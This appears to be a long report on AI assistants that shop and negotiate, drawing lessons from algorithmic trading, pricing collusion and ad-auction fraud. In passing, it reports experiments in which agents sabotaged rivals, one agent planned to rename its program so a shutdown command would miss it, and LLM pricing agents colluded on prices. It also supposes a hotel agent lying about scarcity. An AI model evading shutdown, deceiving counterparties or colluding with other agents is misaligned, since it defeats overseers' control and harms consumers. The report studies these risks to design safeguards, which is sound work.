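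To show that any of these arrangements steers users, someone would have to compare the offers an assistant found with the ones it chose, over many bookings, and check whether payments predicted the choices. A single guest can't do this because she sees only one booking.

Charging the user instead means the maker isn't paid by another party, but some fees create new conflicts of interest. A maker that took 20% of the discount from the list price would earn $15 on the $555 booking. It would earn $29 if the hotel had listed the same stay at $700, so it would profit if its assistant favored hotels with inflated list prices. If the fee were a share of the gap between the price and the guest's limit, she would have a reason to understate her limit. A flat subscription avoids both problems, but it gives the maker little direct reward for an assistant that haggles well, particularly if users can't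 tell when it does.

### The case for a fiduciary duty

A *fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. Aguirre and colleagues argue that people will rely on AI assistants much as they rely on doctors, lawyers and financial advisers, yet no comparable rule requires the assistants to act in their users' interests. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones obvious, and gives priority to the user.

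Their criteria start with removing clear conflicts of interest, such as recommendations that earn money for the system's maker. Where a conflict remains, the assistant should tell the user about it prominently. Users or auditors should be able to see what goals the system pursues. Preferably, users should also be able to adjust those goals, for example by giving privacy more weight than price.

Aguirre and colleagues argue that disclosure isn't enough to let a guest take a commission into account, because companies will bury the notice in terms nobody reads. If the law forbids that, people will see so many notices that they dismiss them, as they do with privacy pop-ups in Europe. The argument is convincing for an assistant that works while its user is on a plane. Even a guest who reads "we may earn a commission" can't tell whether the commission cost her $15.

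Aguirre and colleagues also expect competition to reward loyal assistants, because a user who trusts her assistant will tell it more, which lets it serve her better, and she will prefer it to a disloyal rival. Project Deal casts some doubt on this. People who can't tell a strong agent from a weak one probably can't tell a loyal agent from a slightly disloyal one either, and competition won't reward loyalty that customers don't notice. This is a good argument for a legal duty of loyalty, or at least for having someone other than the user measure it.

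The law of agency already has a suitable list of duties. According to Liu, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an American summary of this law, requires an agent to act loyally, stay within its authority, keep confidences, and be candid and diligent. Diligence matters here because it covers an agent who takes no bribe but never asks for a better price. But the law on electronic contracts treats an assistant as a tool, which has no duties to anyone, so a legislature or court would have to impose them on the company that provides the assistant.

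Loyalty to the user can also go too far. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a man has accidentally arranged to dine with both his wife and a visiting secretary-general on the same evening, so his assistant gets the official's plane delayed. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a loyal assistant would reflect its user's values, including his concern for other people, and would have some fixed ethical limits. They concede that reflecting the user's values doesn't help when the user has no such concern. For the hotel booking, the limits would have to rule out inventing a rival offer to save the guest $20, even if she would like the result.

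A harder objection is that the same company may supply both the guest's assistant and the hotel's merchant agent, and it can't put both customers first in the same negotiation. A strict duty might then force large providers to give up one group of customers, or leave guests without the assistants that merchants now pay for.

Human agents face this problem too. Under the Restatement, they may act for both sides if both clients know and consent, and the agent deals fairly with each. Separation is easier with software, because a human broker can't forget the buyer's limit when he talks to the seller, but a provider can run two agents that share no data, as Anthropic did for its employees in Project Deal. One agent would owe its loyalty to the guest and the other to the hotel.

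Even with separation, a provider that earns more from hotels could give them its strongest model and guests a cheaper one. The Project Deal results suggest that guests would then pay more without noticing. The duty might therefore have to require the provider to tell guests that the hotel has a better model, or to offer them the same one for a fee.

Another reply is that one system serving everyone may do better than a loyal agent for each person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents act for simulated users in four everyday settings with shared resources, such as a common budget or a group food order. In all four, groups did worse when each user had an agent than when one agent served everyone. Sharing a budget is different from bargaining with a seller, but Erdogan and colleagues found something similar in their trading game. A mediator that had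 access to both sides' values and aimed for the largest total gain produced nearly optimal swaps.

In the hotel example, a mediator that knew the guest's limit of $600 and the hotel's minimum of $495 might set the price at the midpoint, $547.50, and each side would gain $52.50. But the guest could do better by claiming a limit of $560, which would lower the midpoint to $527.50 and raise her gain to $72.50. The hotel could overstate its minimum in the same way, and if both exaggerated enough, the mediator would find no deal. So even with a neutral mediator, the guest would want her own adviser to decide what to tell it.

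## Lessons from automated trading and algorithmic pricing

Even a loyal assistant can lose its user's money if the market it trades in fails. Financial exchanges have the longest experience of such failures because programs have traded with each other there for decades, faster than any person can follow. Exchanges and their regulators have had to deal with malfunctioning programs and with traders who deceive other people's programs. Pricing software used by landlords and online shops has added another problem by keeping prices high.

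### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell roughly 600 points in about five minutes, then quickly regained most of that loss. Two US regulators investigated: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Their joint report, published that September and included in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, begins with one large sale.

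At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that kept its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

That target makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy. But much of the volume that afternoon came from fast trading programs passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while buying only about 200 more than they sold. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster, although there were few real buyers, and it finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the same company had used people as well as programs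 that took price and time into account, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

At 2:45:28, the futures exchange CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Its *stop logic* does this automatically when a chain of waiting orders is about to push the price too far. The pause gave buyers time to return, and the price began to recover.

Some individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, but CME Group notes that orders were then rerouted to other venues, where there may have been fewer buyers. Accenture, which had been trading at about $40, sold for one cent at 2:47:54. Over 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below what they had been a few moments earlier.

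People still disagree about how much blame the fund deserves. In a statement on the findings, CME Group (2010) called the fund's sales genuine hedging and said that CME's own credit checks, order size limits, price bands and stop logic had worked as designed. CME was defending its own market, but the five-second pause supports its claim about the stop logic. Prosecutors later said that a British trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed to the crash with deceptive orders, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in November 2016 (JD Supra). On either account, the fund's program followed its users' instructions.

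Assistants could get into similar loops. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described an experiment in which AI agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic's explanation is that agents built on the same model and given similar information tend to make the same choice, so if one decides badly, the others probably will too. In another test, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their work the same file-branch name. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents run on different models and know different things. But Muse alone placed more than half of the agent orders on Forter's network in late November. If a snowstorm closed an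 airport, thousands of Muse assistants might repeatedly ask the same few hotels for rooms, even though each was acting sensibly for its own user.

### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because a technician had missed one server, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

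Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that began that morning. The technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders, and nobody checked his work. The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled a customer's order. Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the function. So when 212 small customer orders set off Power Peg, it kept sending new orders to the market. By the time Knight stopped it, Power Peg had made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of shares sold short.

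The company had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". When the SEC announced the charges, it said Knight had not designed these emails as alerts but still could have used them to fix the problem. After the opening, managers saw shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. Engineers then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

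Knight had a price check that limited order prices to within 9.5% of the market price. The check did not apply to the 212 customer orders, and it would not have helped much if it had, because the mistake was in the number of orders Knight sent, and most of the individual prices were reasonable.

A user's $600 ceiling on a hotel stay has the same weakness when her assistant makes two bookings, each under the limit.

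### Controls on trading errors

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers that send orders to US exchanges, whether for themselves or for customers. These brokers must have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would put a customer or the broker over a preset limit on total credit or capital. The controls must also block orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, and orders that look like duplicates.

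The broker must control these checks itself, not leave them to the customer whose program is trading. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the company had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that he did not notice. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to NYU Law, on top of the $460 million it had already lost.

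The SEC also criticized Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its system with those coming in. An assistant's developer could fairly easily compare the assistant's purchases with its users' requests. If 212 users have each asked for one hotel stay, the payment system should refuse to pay for a 213th, and it can do so without determining why the assistant tried to book it.

*Price bands* stop trades that are too far from recent prices. Since 2013, large US stocks have generally had to trade within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes, a rule that would have prevented anyone from buying Accenture for a cent. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes on every exchange.

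A *kill switch* cancels a program's outstanding orders and prevents it from sending more. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one. Firms also need instructions for using it. At Knight Capital, engineers spent the morning looking for the fault while the system continued to trade. Disconnecting the system first would have limited the damage.

For AI agents, the switch should also cut off something the agent does not control. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents received conflicting instructions to rewrite the same piece of software in different languages. They began sabotaging each other, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 planned to give its program a random name so that a rival's shutdown command would miss it. The agent was evading a rival, not its owner, but an owner's command that finds programs by name would fail in the same way. Freezing the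 assistant's payment card or signing key would still work.

Exchanges can also cancel *clearly erroneous* trades, those made at prices far from the market price. After the Flash Crash, Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60% off the market price, a cutoff that traders could not have known when they traded. Later that year, the exchanges adopted fixed thresholds, including one of 30% for events that affect more than 20 stocks. Few of Knight's trades were that far off, so the exchanges canceled trades in only six stocks and Knight bore nearly all of the loss.

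Fixed thresholds for canceling trades are harsh on a firm that makes a mistake, but they let everyone else rely on their trades and give firms a reason to check their own programs. Contract law is less predictable. In *Quoine v B2C2*, for example, the judges disagreed about trades made at an absurd cryptocurrency price. Avoiding the need for cancellations is better still. Duffy (2010), who headed CME, told the Senate that CME did not cancel or reprice any trades after the Flash Crash.

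### Spoofing

*Spoofing* means placing orders one intends to cancel, to make other traders believe supply or demand has changed. In *United States v. Michael Coscia*, a federal appeals court gave the example of a trader who wants to buy corn at $3.00 a bushel when the price is $3.05. He places large orders to sell at $3.04, then $3.03 and so on. Other traders see a lot of corn for sale and lower their prices. When the price reaches $3.00, he buys a small amount and cancels the large orders before anyone can accept them.

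Congress banned the practice in 2010, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was the first person a jury convicted under the ban. He had commissioned two programs that worked much as in the corn example. In one set of copper trades, they pushed the price up and sold five contracts, then pushed it down and bought five back, in about two-thirds of a second. He repeated this tens of thousands of times over ten weeks in 2011 and made $1.4 million. The court sentenced him to three years in prison.

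Coscia argued that his large orders were real, since anyone quick enough could have accepted them. He also pointed out that fast traders cancel 98% of their orders, so cancellations alone prove very little. Prosecutors therefore compared the way he treated his large orders with the way he treated his small ones, and with what other traders did. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017) relied on figures such as these:

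| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other fast traders |
| Average order as a share of average trade | About 1,600% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

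The jury also heard from the programs' designer, who testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy". He said they canceled the large orders after a few milliseconds, after a small order had gone through, or as soon as somebody accepted part of a large one. A trader who wanted to complete the large orders would have had no use for that last rule.

The court distinguished spoofing from a *fill-or-kill* order, which cancels itself unless somebody accepts all of it immediately. A trader who places a fill-or-kill order does want the deal. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) also explains that spoofing depends on the trader's intent when placing the order. Recklessness isn't enough, but a single order can count as spoofing if the trader had the required intent. The regulator looks at the market at the time and at the trader's pattern of orders, including how many were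 filled.

An assistant could do something similar by asking ten hotels to hold rooms it never plans to book, so that the date looks busy and a friend's hotel can charge more. A single unused hold would be poor evidence of manipulation, because an honest assistant may hold three rooms while its user decides and then release two. But regularly holding 200 rooms and booking one would be hard to explain as ordinary shopping.

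The same method can expose lies told in words. An investigator with a hotel's messages and vacancy records could count how often its agent wrote "only one room left" when there were 40. If it did so on all 300 nights checked, a misunderstanding would be an unlikely explanation. The investigator needs both sets of records, but a guest has only her own messages.

Intent is much harder to infer from a language model. Coscia's programs contained explicit rules for avoiding trades, and their human designer could describe what Coscia had asked for. A hotel might only tell its agent to get the best price, and the agent might discover by itself that falsely claiming rooms are scarce works. Because the hotel didn't plan the deception, a ban that requires intent could leave nobody to punish.

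Even on regulated markets, the CFTC does not intend to apply its spoofing rule to authorized communications before a trade, and bargaining between assistants consists almost entirely of such communications. Consumer law on deceptive practices, which does not require intent, is a better fit for false claims by a hotel's agent. For misleading holds, a small charge may work better than a prohibition because nobody would have to determine what the assistant intended. At $5 for each unused hold, an honest assistant that released two rooms would cost its user $10, while one that held 200 and booked one would cost $995.

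### How prices rise without an agreement

Suppose two hotels have equally good rooms, and neither would accept less than $495 for a three-night stay. Ten guests a week compare their prices and book the cheaper one, or split evenly if the prices are the same. If both hotels charge $555, each gets five guests and earns $300 a week more than its minimum.

If one hotel cuts its price to $545, it gets all ten guests and gains $500 that week. When the rival matches the cut, each hotel again gets five guests but gains only $250. The first hotel gains an extra $200 in the first week, then $50 a week less than before the cut, so four more weeks cancel out the extra $200. It may still cut its price, particularly if it needs money now.

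But suppose the rival's software checks prices every minute and matches them immediately. If guests book evenly through the week, the first hotel gains about two cents from cutting its price before its rival responds, and then loses $50 a week. A program that has learned this will leave the price at $555, and so will the rival's. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. Neither program has to send a message, and guests pay more than they would if the hotels competed.

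Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple programs could learn to collude without being told to. The programs set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market, where they could see past prices but could not communicate. They used Q-learning, a method that long predates language models, in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each.

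The researchers scored the results as (π − πN)/(πM − πN), where π is the sellers' average profit, πN their profit under normal competition, and πM what they would earn as a single monopoly. A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. Two sellers typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9. The score fell with more sellers, but even four earned considerably more than they would have under competition.

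High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To test this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both prices climbed back. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, which is what keeps a cartel together.

The main doubt was whether pricing programs would learn to keep prices high outside a simulation, since they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn and a real seller would lose a lot of money in the meantime. Language models don't have that problem because their training data already includes writing about price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds. The agents reached prices above the competitive level although their instructions did not mention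 collusion. Small changes to the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, so a business could raise prices this way without realizing that it had asked for anything improper.

Anthropic found that newer agents began colluding almost immediately when they had a private channel. In its pricing game, three to eight agents each bought the product at a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximize their own profit. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had agreed on minimum prices. After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

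The version with private messages is strong evidence of collusion, since the agents said what they were doing. The other version is harder to interpret, because sellers with the same costs would also match prices if they competed fiercely, though at a little over 10. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but doesn't report how far above 10 the prices were or how often they matched. The agents were also all Claude models, which may predict each other more easily than a mixture of models would.

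### RealPage and the new state laws

US antitrust law treats Anthropic's two versions differently. An agreement on minimum prices is illegal, and a court would probably attribute the agents' agreement to the companies using them. Watching a competitor's public prices and matching them is normally legal, because there is no agreement. Guests could pay the same high price either way, but they would have a legal claim only if the agents had agreed on prices.

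In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and leases, and that its software used this data to recommend rents to all of them. The landlords did not have to talk to each other, because each dealt with RealPage. The company denied breaking the law and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

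Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents. It could train its models on such data only if the data was at least 12 months old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid the government nothing. More than two dozen companies, mostly landlords, agreed to pay over $141 million to settle separate suits by tenants.

Guests sued several Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, and in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the hotels. On appeal, the guests did not claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, and the court held that separate decisions to license the same product did not restrain competition. Two hotels may therefore be able to use the same merchant agent if it keeps their information separate.

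States have started to write more specific rules. New York's law, in force since December 2025, targets software that coordinates rents among landlords, and applies even if the landlords act only with reckless disregard. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers any industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Businesses may not use one as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or force another business to adopt its recommendations. The law also makes it easier for a case to reach discovery, when the parties must hand over their records.

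These laws deal mainly with shared software. Neither clearly covers two hotels whose different agents each read the other hotel's public website and decide not to start a price war. A law against that would be hard to write because hotels have to look at competitors' prices to compete.

### Whether verifiable promises help cartels

Sellers in a cartel, like a guest with an unsecured hold, have trouble making their promises credible. Each seller promises to keep its price up but can gain by secretly cutting it, and no court will enforce an illegal agreement. Tools that make promises credible, such as signatures, deposits and self-executing contracts, might therefore also help sellers collude.

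Cartels have already used software to fix prices. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters through Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers. They had agreed to use algorithms to coordinate their prices, and he wrote code to carry out the agreement.

Signed records could help sellers enforce a secret price agreement. Suppose the two hotels have secretly agreed to charge $555, and each has deposited $500 with a program that pays the deposit to the other hotel on proof of a discount. Their agents negotiate with guests in private. A hotel that wins an extra guest by charging $545 gains $50, so it will discount if fewer than one in ten of these deals is discovered. Without signed records, it could probably avoid being caught. But guests' assistants may show one hotel's signed offer to the other in the hope of a better price, which gives the second hotel proof of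 the discount. If that happened with one discounted booking in five, each discount would cost the hotel an average of $100, and it would have no reason to offer any.

Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In CT-Bench, contracts enforced by code helped even selfish players cooperate, and two sellers could use the same kind of contract against their customers. Anthropic's pricing game is evidence against it, at least for public prices. The agents colluded without signatures or deposits, so verification would have added little.

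A cartel that relied on signed records would also face practical difficulties. A signed $545 offer would prove that a hotel had discounted once, but a hotel couldn't use signed $555 offers to prove that it never discounted, because it could sell some rooms by telephone. Each signature would also give prosecutors evidence that the signer couldn't plausibly deny. If the hotels had no agreement, a guest who showed one hotel's signed offer to a rival would usually get a lower price.

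On balance, the danger is real where prices are private and only a few sellers compete. It depends more on who can see the signatures than on the signatures themselves. An assistant could show a rival offer to a neutral service, which would confirm that it had seen a lower price without revealing the hotel or the amount. The user would keep much of their bargaining power, and a cartel would get much less information. An auditor could still see the full record, and competitors could receive market data only after a delay, as in RealPage's settlement.

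### Exchanges compared with the open web

Controls from financial markets work partly because exchanges have arranged the market to suit them:

| Feature | On an exchange | When assistants shop on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Orders arrive through known members, whom the exchange can fine or expel | Anyone can set up an agent or a shop |
| Standard goods | Every E-mini contract for a given date is the same | Rooms differ in noise, view and cancellation terms |
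| Single rulebook | The same rules on errors and halts bind both sides | Each shop, assistant and payment company has its own terms |
| Central clearing | A clearing house guarantees both sides of each trade | The buyer depends on the seller, or on a card refund |
| Full records | Regulators can trace orders, changes and cancellations | Each company keeps part of the record for as long as it chooses |

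Even stock exchanges had to add some safeguards after things went wrong. During the Flash Crash of 2010, US exchanges had somewhat different trading rules, so a slowdown on the New York Stock Exchange did not stop Accenture shares from falling on other exchanges. Regulators took almost five months to publish their full findings. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a combined record of every order.

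Standard goods may be the easiest of these features to overlook. A trader buying an E-mini futures contract doesn't need the seller to describe it, but an assistant has to decide whom to believe about every room, and some models do this badly. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

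The lack of a clearing house already matters in trade between agents. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited estimate that agents on the Virtuals platform made more than $3 million in transactions without escrow or any check on what they received. A clearing house for hotel rooms would have to judge whether each guest got the promised room, which is much harder than settling a futures contract in cash.

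Spending caps carry over well from automated trading to AI assistants. A wallet or bank can enforce a user's total budget without cooperation from sellers such as hotels, much as a broker enforces a trader's limit. The cap has to count pending purchases, unlike Knight Capital's limits on some of its trading groups, which ignored outstanding orders. It also has to be stored where the language model can't change it.

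Logs are useful for AI assistants too, though less so when each company has only its own. An assistant's maker can record what the user asked for, what the agents said and what the assistant paid, and alert a person when the three don't match. A specific person has to be responsible for reading these alerts, unlike Knight's 97 emails, which went to a whole group of employees.

Price bands work only partly. An assistant can compare a quote with the list price and with other hotels, so it can halt when quoted $18.50 a night for a $210 room. But a hotel room has no continuous market price, and a 5% band would block the $555 deal, which is 12% below the list price. A band wide enough to allow real bargains would miss many mistakes.

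Canceling erroneous trades depends almost entirely on having an exchange. Nasdaq could reverse a sale because both sides had accepted its rules in advance. No one has that authority over a guest and a hotel with no prior agreement, unless they booked through a marketplace whose terms cover errors. Spoofing surveillance has a similar limit. It compares a trader's orders across the market, but a hotel can't see the holds an assistant has placed elsewhere.

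Halts are the hardest safeguard to apply to AI assistants. A user can stop her own assistant, and Meta could stop every copy of Muse at once, but nobody can pause the whole market as CME did. If Meta paused Muse during a rush for hotel rooms, the remaining rooms would go to users of Grok and ChatGPT. Each company would therefore have a reason to wait for the others to stop first.

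## Lessons from automated advertising auctions

Programs have traded online ads since the late 2000s with nobody reviewing individual purchases and without most of the safeguards that keep a stock exchange orderly. Sellers lied about who they were, auctioneers changed the rules without telling bidders, and intermediaries took fees that their customers couldn't trace.

### How a real-time auction works

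Suppose the hotel wants to advertise to people who read a newspaper's travel pages. Advertisers usually quote prices per thousand views, so at $6 per thousand, showing the ad once costs 0.6 cents.

When a reader opens an article, software on the page requests an ad from an *ad exchange*, which auctions the ad space for that one view through *real-time bidding*. The exchange sends a *bid request* to many buying programs, giving the site's domain, the page, the size of the space and some details about the reader, such as her device and rough location. Each program bids for many advertisers. It checks whether any of them wants to reach this reader and replies with a price and an ad, usually within about a tenth of a second. The exchange picks a winner, and the reader's browser loads the ad.

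The hotel's money may go through an advertising agency, a buying platform, an exchange and one or more resellers before it reaches the newspaper, and each intermediary keeps a share.

The hotel's buying program never visits the page. It relies entirely on the bid request, which the seller's side wrote. The ad then appears for a few seconds on someone else's screen. The hotel's report afterward lists site names taken from the same requests, so if the requests were false, the report is false too. Unlike a guest who arrives to find that the room they paid for doesn't exist, an advertiser may never learn that it paid for a view that didn't happen.

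### Fake newspapers

In 2017, the *Financial Times* searched for counterfeit versions of its own ad space. It found 10 exchanges selling display ads supposedly on FT.com and 15 selling video ads, though the paper did not sell video ads through exchanges. It estimated the value of the fraud at about £1 million a month.

The fraud-detection company White Ops had exposed a larger operation, Methbot, in December 2016. Methbot's operators rented servers and ran programs on them that imitated people watching videos. The programs loaded blank pages, passed them off as pages from some 6,000 well-known sites, and faked mouse movements to fool the code that advertisers use to detect bots. White Ops estimated the takings at $3 million to $5 million a day. Prosecutors, who later convicted the leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, put the losses at more than $7 million over about two years, presumably the amount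 they could prove. At the rate White Ops estimated, Methbot would have taken that much in two or three days. The gap between the two estimates suggests that buyers could see little of what they were buying.

Methbot worked because buyers had no quick way to check who was allowed to sell a newspaper's space. In 2017, the IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, released a simple fix called *ads.txt*, a text file that a site publishes to list the exchanges that sell its space and its account number at each. In 2019, it added *sellers.json*, a file in which an exchange publishes who owns each account, and the *supply chain object*, a list in the bid request of every company that has handled the sale.

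Suppose a request offers space on newspaper.example. It has passed through account 4821 at Exchange A and then account 112 at Exchange B, which sends it to the hotel's buying program. The program can make these checks:

| Check | Where it looks | What it should find |
|---|---|---|
| May Exchange A sell this space? | The newspaper's ads.txt | Exchange A, account 4821, direct |
| May Exchange B resell it? | The newspaper's ads.txt | Exchange B, account 112, reseller |
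| Who owns account 4821? | Exchange A's sellers.json | The newspaper |
| Who owns account 112? | Exchange B's sellers.json | Exchange A |
| Is anybody missing? | The supply chain object | A mark that the chain is complete |

If a fraudster offered the same space from account 9035 at Exchange B, the program would not find that account in the newspaper's file, so it would not bid.

The ads.txt check catches a lot of fraud where fraud is common. In 2018, Guardian US tested it with Google and the agency MightyHive by buying ad space labeled as the Guardian's. Without the check, 72% of the money for video ads went to sellers that the Guardian had not authorized. Display ads had almost no such problem. The test covered only one publisher, so the 72% figure is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

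*A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir et al., 2019) tracked ads.txt for 15 months. More than 60% of the publishers studied among the 100,000 most popular sites had adopted the standard, and exchanges mostly seemed to respect it. But major exchanges still bought unauthorized views, and many of the files contained errors.

The files can also fail when everything in them is spelled correctly. Many publishers list hundreds of resellers and rarely review them, and any of them can sell fake views that pass the check. Integral Ad Science, an ad-measurement company, reported in 2020 that a scheme it named 404bot had done this by inventing page addresses on real sites, costing advertisers at least $15 million. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria et al.) found that misinformation sites shared seller accounts with unrelated sites, so reputable brands bought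 ad space on the misinformation sites without knowing it. An exchange may also mark an account's owner as confidential, so buyers who look up the account can't see who owns it.

A buyer can verify a seller's identity and still not get what it expected. In 2024, the research firm Adalytics reported that Forbes had been running a separate section of its site with far more ads than its normal pages. Advertisers were buying from the real Forbes, but they thought they were buying its normal pages. Similarly, a hotel with a valid Agent Card signature can still give a guest a noisy room above the bar.

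### Why few sellers signed their bid requests

An ads.txt file doesn't prove that a particular request came from the newspaper. Exchange B knows that Exchange A sent it the request, but has to rely on Exchange A's account of what happened earlier. The IAB Tech Lab's *ads.cert*, published in 2018, would have filled this gap. The newspaper would sign the main facts in each request, and any buyer could use the newspaper's public key to check that no reseller had changed them.

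Hardly anyone used the original ads.cert signatures because they required OpenRTB 3.0, a redesign of the bid request that was incompatible with the version everyone already had, and few companies switched. A new ads.cert in 2021 dropped that requirement and instead had neighboring companies in the chain prove their identities to each other. This was easier to set up, but it no longer gave the buyer a signed statement from the publisher. The new version did not catch on widely either.

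Awkward timing can't fully explain why signing didn't catch on. Signing a request takes computing time, while an ad view sells for a fraction of a cent and most requests earn a given buyer nothing. The text files had already stopped the crudest fraud at almost no cost. Exchanges that took a percentage of every sale had little reason to pay for a tool that would reduce sales. And as long as most honest requests were unsigned, a missing signature wasn't suspicious, so a swindler could leave it out.

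The cost of checking signatures should matter much less for assistants, because a few milliseconds of computing costs very little compared with a $555 booking. Missing signatures are a more serious problem, because a store that accepts unsigned messages gets little protection from checking the signed ones. Sites adopted ads.txt quickly after Google said in 2017 that its buying tool would stop buying from sellers not listed in a site's file. Signed agent messages probably need something similar, such as a card network or a large shopping platform that refuses unsigned orders or charges more to process them.

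### What an honest bidder should do

A bidder can know who is selling and still lose money if the auctioneer lies about the rules. Exchanges have mostly used *first-price auctions*, in which the highest bidder pays its own bid, and *second-price auctions*, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a thousand views are worth $6 to the hotel, and the best rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. In a second-price auction, the hotel should bid $6. It wins 60% of the time and pays $3 on average when it does, so it gains an average of $1.80 per thousand views auctioned. If it bid more, the only extra views it won would cost more than they are worth, and if it bid less, it would lose some that are worth buying.

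In a first-price auction, the same honest bid gains nothing, because the hotel pays $6 for something worth $6. A bid of b wins with probability b/10 and gains 6 − b if it wins, so the average gain is b(6 − b)/10. The best bid is $3, which gains 90 cents on average.

If an exchange advertises second-price auctions but secretly charges winners what they bid, the hotel's gain falls from $1.80 to zero. The hotel should have bid $3, but it had no reason to think so.

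A subtler change keeps the second-price rule but adds a secret minimum price based on the hotel's earlier bids. If the exchange notices that the hotel always bids $6, it can set a minimum of $5.70 just for that hotel. The hotel still wins 60% of the time, but its average gain drops to about 18 cents. The exchange has learned from the hotel's honest bids how much it can charge, much as a hotel could learn from a customer's leaked spending limit.

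The hotel sees what it paid but not the losing bids, so it can't tell from a single purchase whether the exchange is honest. It can tell by comparing prices over thousands of purchases, but only if it has a fair idea of what rivals bid. An honest second-price auction would sell it about 30% of all views for less than $3, while an exchange with the secret minimum would sell it none at that price.

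An exchange can change its auction rules in ways that comparing prices would not reveal. In 2018, Index Exchange admitted that it had been reusing losing bids in later auctions for the same reader. An advertiser that bid to appear beside one article could end up beside another. The bid requests did not disclose the practice, and Index Exchange stopped after it became public.

### Google's auction programs

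Google had more opportunity than anyone to favor itself. It runs DFP, the software that many publishers use to manage their ad space, as well as the exchange AdX and popular buying tools for advertisers. This is like one company supplying a hotel guest's assistant, the hotel's agent and the marketplace where the two meet.

DFP's *First Look* policy let AdX buy a view before other exchanges could make live bids for it. Publishers responded with *header bidding*, in which software on the page collects bids from several exchanges before DFP chooses. But DFP gave AdX a *Last Look* at the best of those bids. If a rival exchange offered $4 and a bidder on AdX was willing to pay $6, AdX could win at $4.01. Without Last Look, that bidder might have offered $5, and the publisher would have earned 99 cents more. Bidders on other exchanges also did badly, because they tended to win only the views that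 nobody on AdX wanted at that price.

Google ended Last Look when it moved AdX to first-price auctions in 2019. It also introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum for AdX than for other exchanges.

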